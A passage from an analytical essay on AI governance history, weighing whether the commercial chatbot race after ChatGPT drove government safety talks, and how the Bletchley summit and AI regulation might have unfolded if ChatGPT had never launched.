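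Incentives and cost together explain most of what the companies did and why governments preferred declarations to laws. Opportunity best explains why the first summit took place in Britain and took the form it did, and industry interest helps explain the summit's weak terms. What companies and officials learned affected when they acted, but much of what officials learned came from the companies.

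### Did the race cause the talks?

Governments were responding to the companies' behaviour as well as to ChatGPT. The pause letter, Hinton's warning, the British institute's founding paper and Clifford's case for government testing all came after Google and Microsoft had rushed out their chatbots, and all cited competition between companies.

But officials had other reasons to talk, including weapons risks that companies could not test for alone. The G7 talks also covered copyright and disinformation, which would have caused problems no matter how slowly companies released their models. The race probably made the British and American governments act sooner and gave them a stronger argument for testing models themselves. It is less likely to be the reason they first became concerned about AI.

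### What would have happened without ChatGPT?

Another chatbot would not necessarily have had the same effect. Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to American adults in August 2022, drew mostly mockery. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, but took down the public demo after three days because users had shown that it made up facts. To cause a similar shock, a product had to be easy to use and good enough for people to forgive its mistakes.

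Several better products were close to release, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's LaMDA and the assistant that OpenAI had considered launching with GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft was also preparing to use GPT-4 in Bing. Unless all four companies had held back, Google would probably have faced a popular chatbot from a competitor by the middle of 2023. The corporate race would then have started a few months later than it did. It might also have been more abrupt, because GPT-4 would have been a much stronger first product than GPT-3.5.

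The chip controls of October 2022 came before ChatGPT, so they would have been the same. The European law is less certain. Member states were already arguing about general-purpose models in 2022, but Parliament agreed its position in June 2023, and a shock that summer would have left negotiators only a few months to add duties for the models' developers.

The Bletchley summit, held 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, depended even more on timing. If the shock had come with GPT-4 in March 2023 and everything else had followed at the same pace, Sunak could still have held the summit in February 2024. A delay of eight months would have pushed it to July 2024, the month he lost the election.
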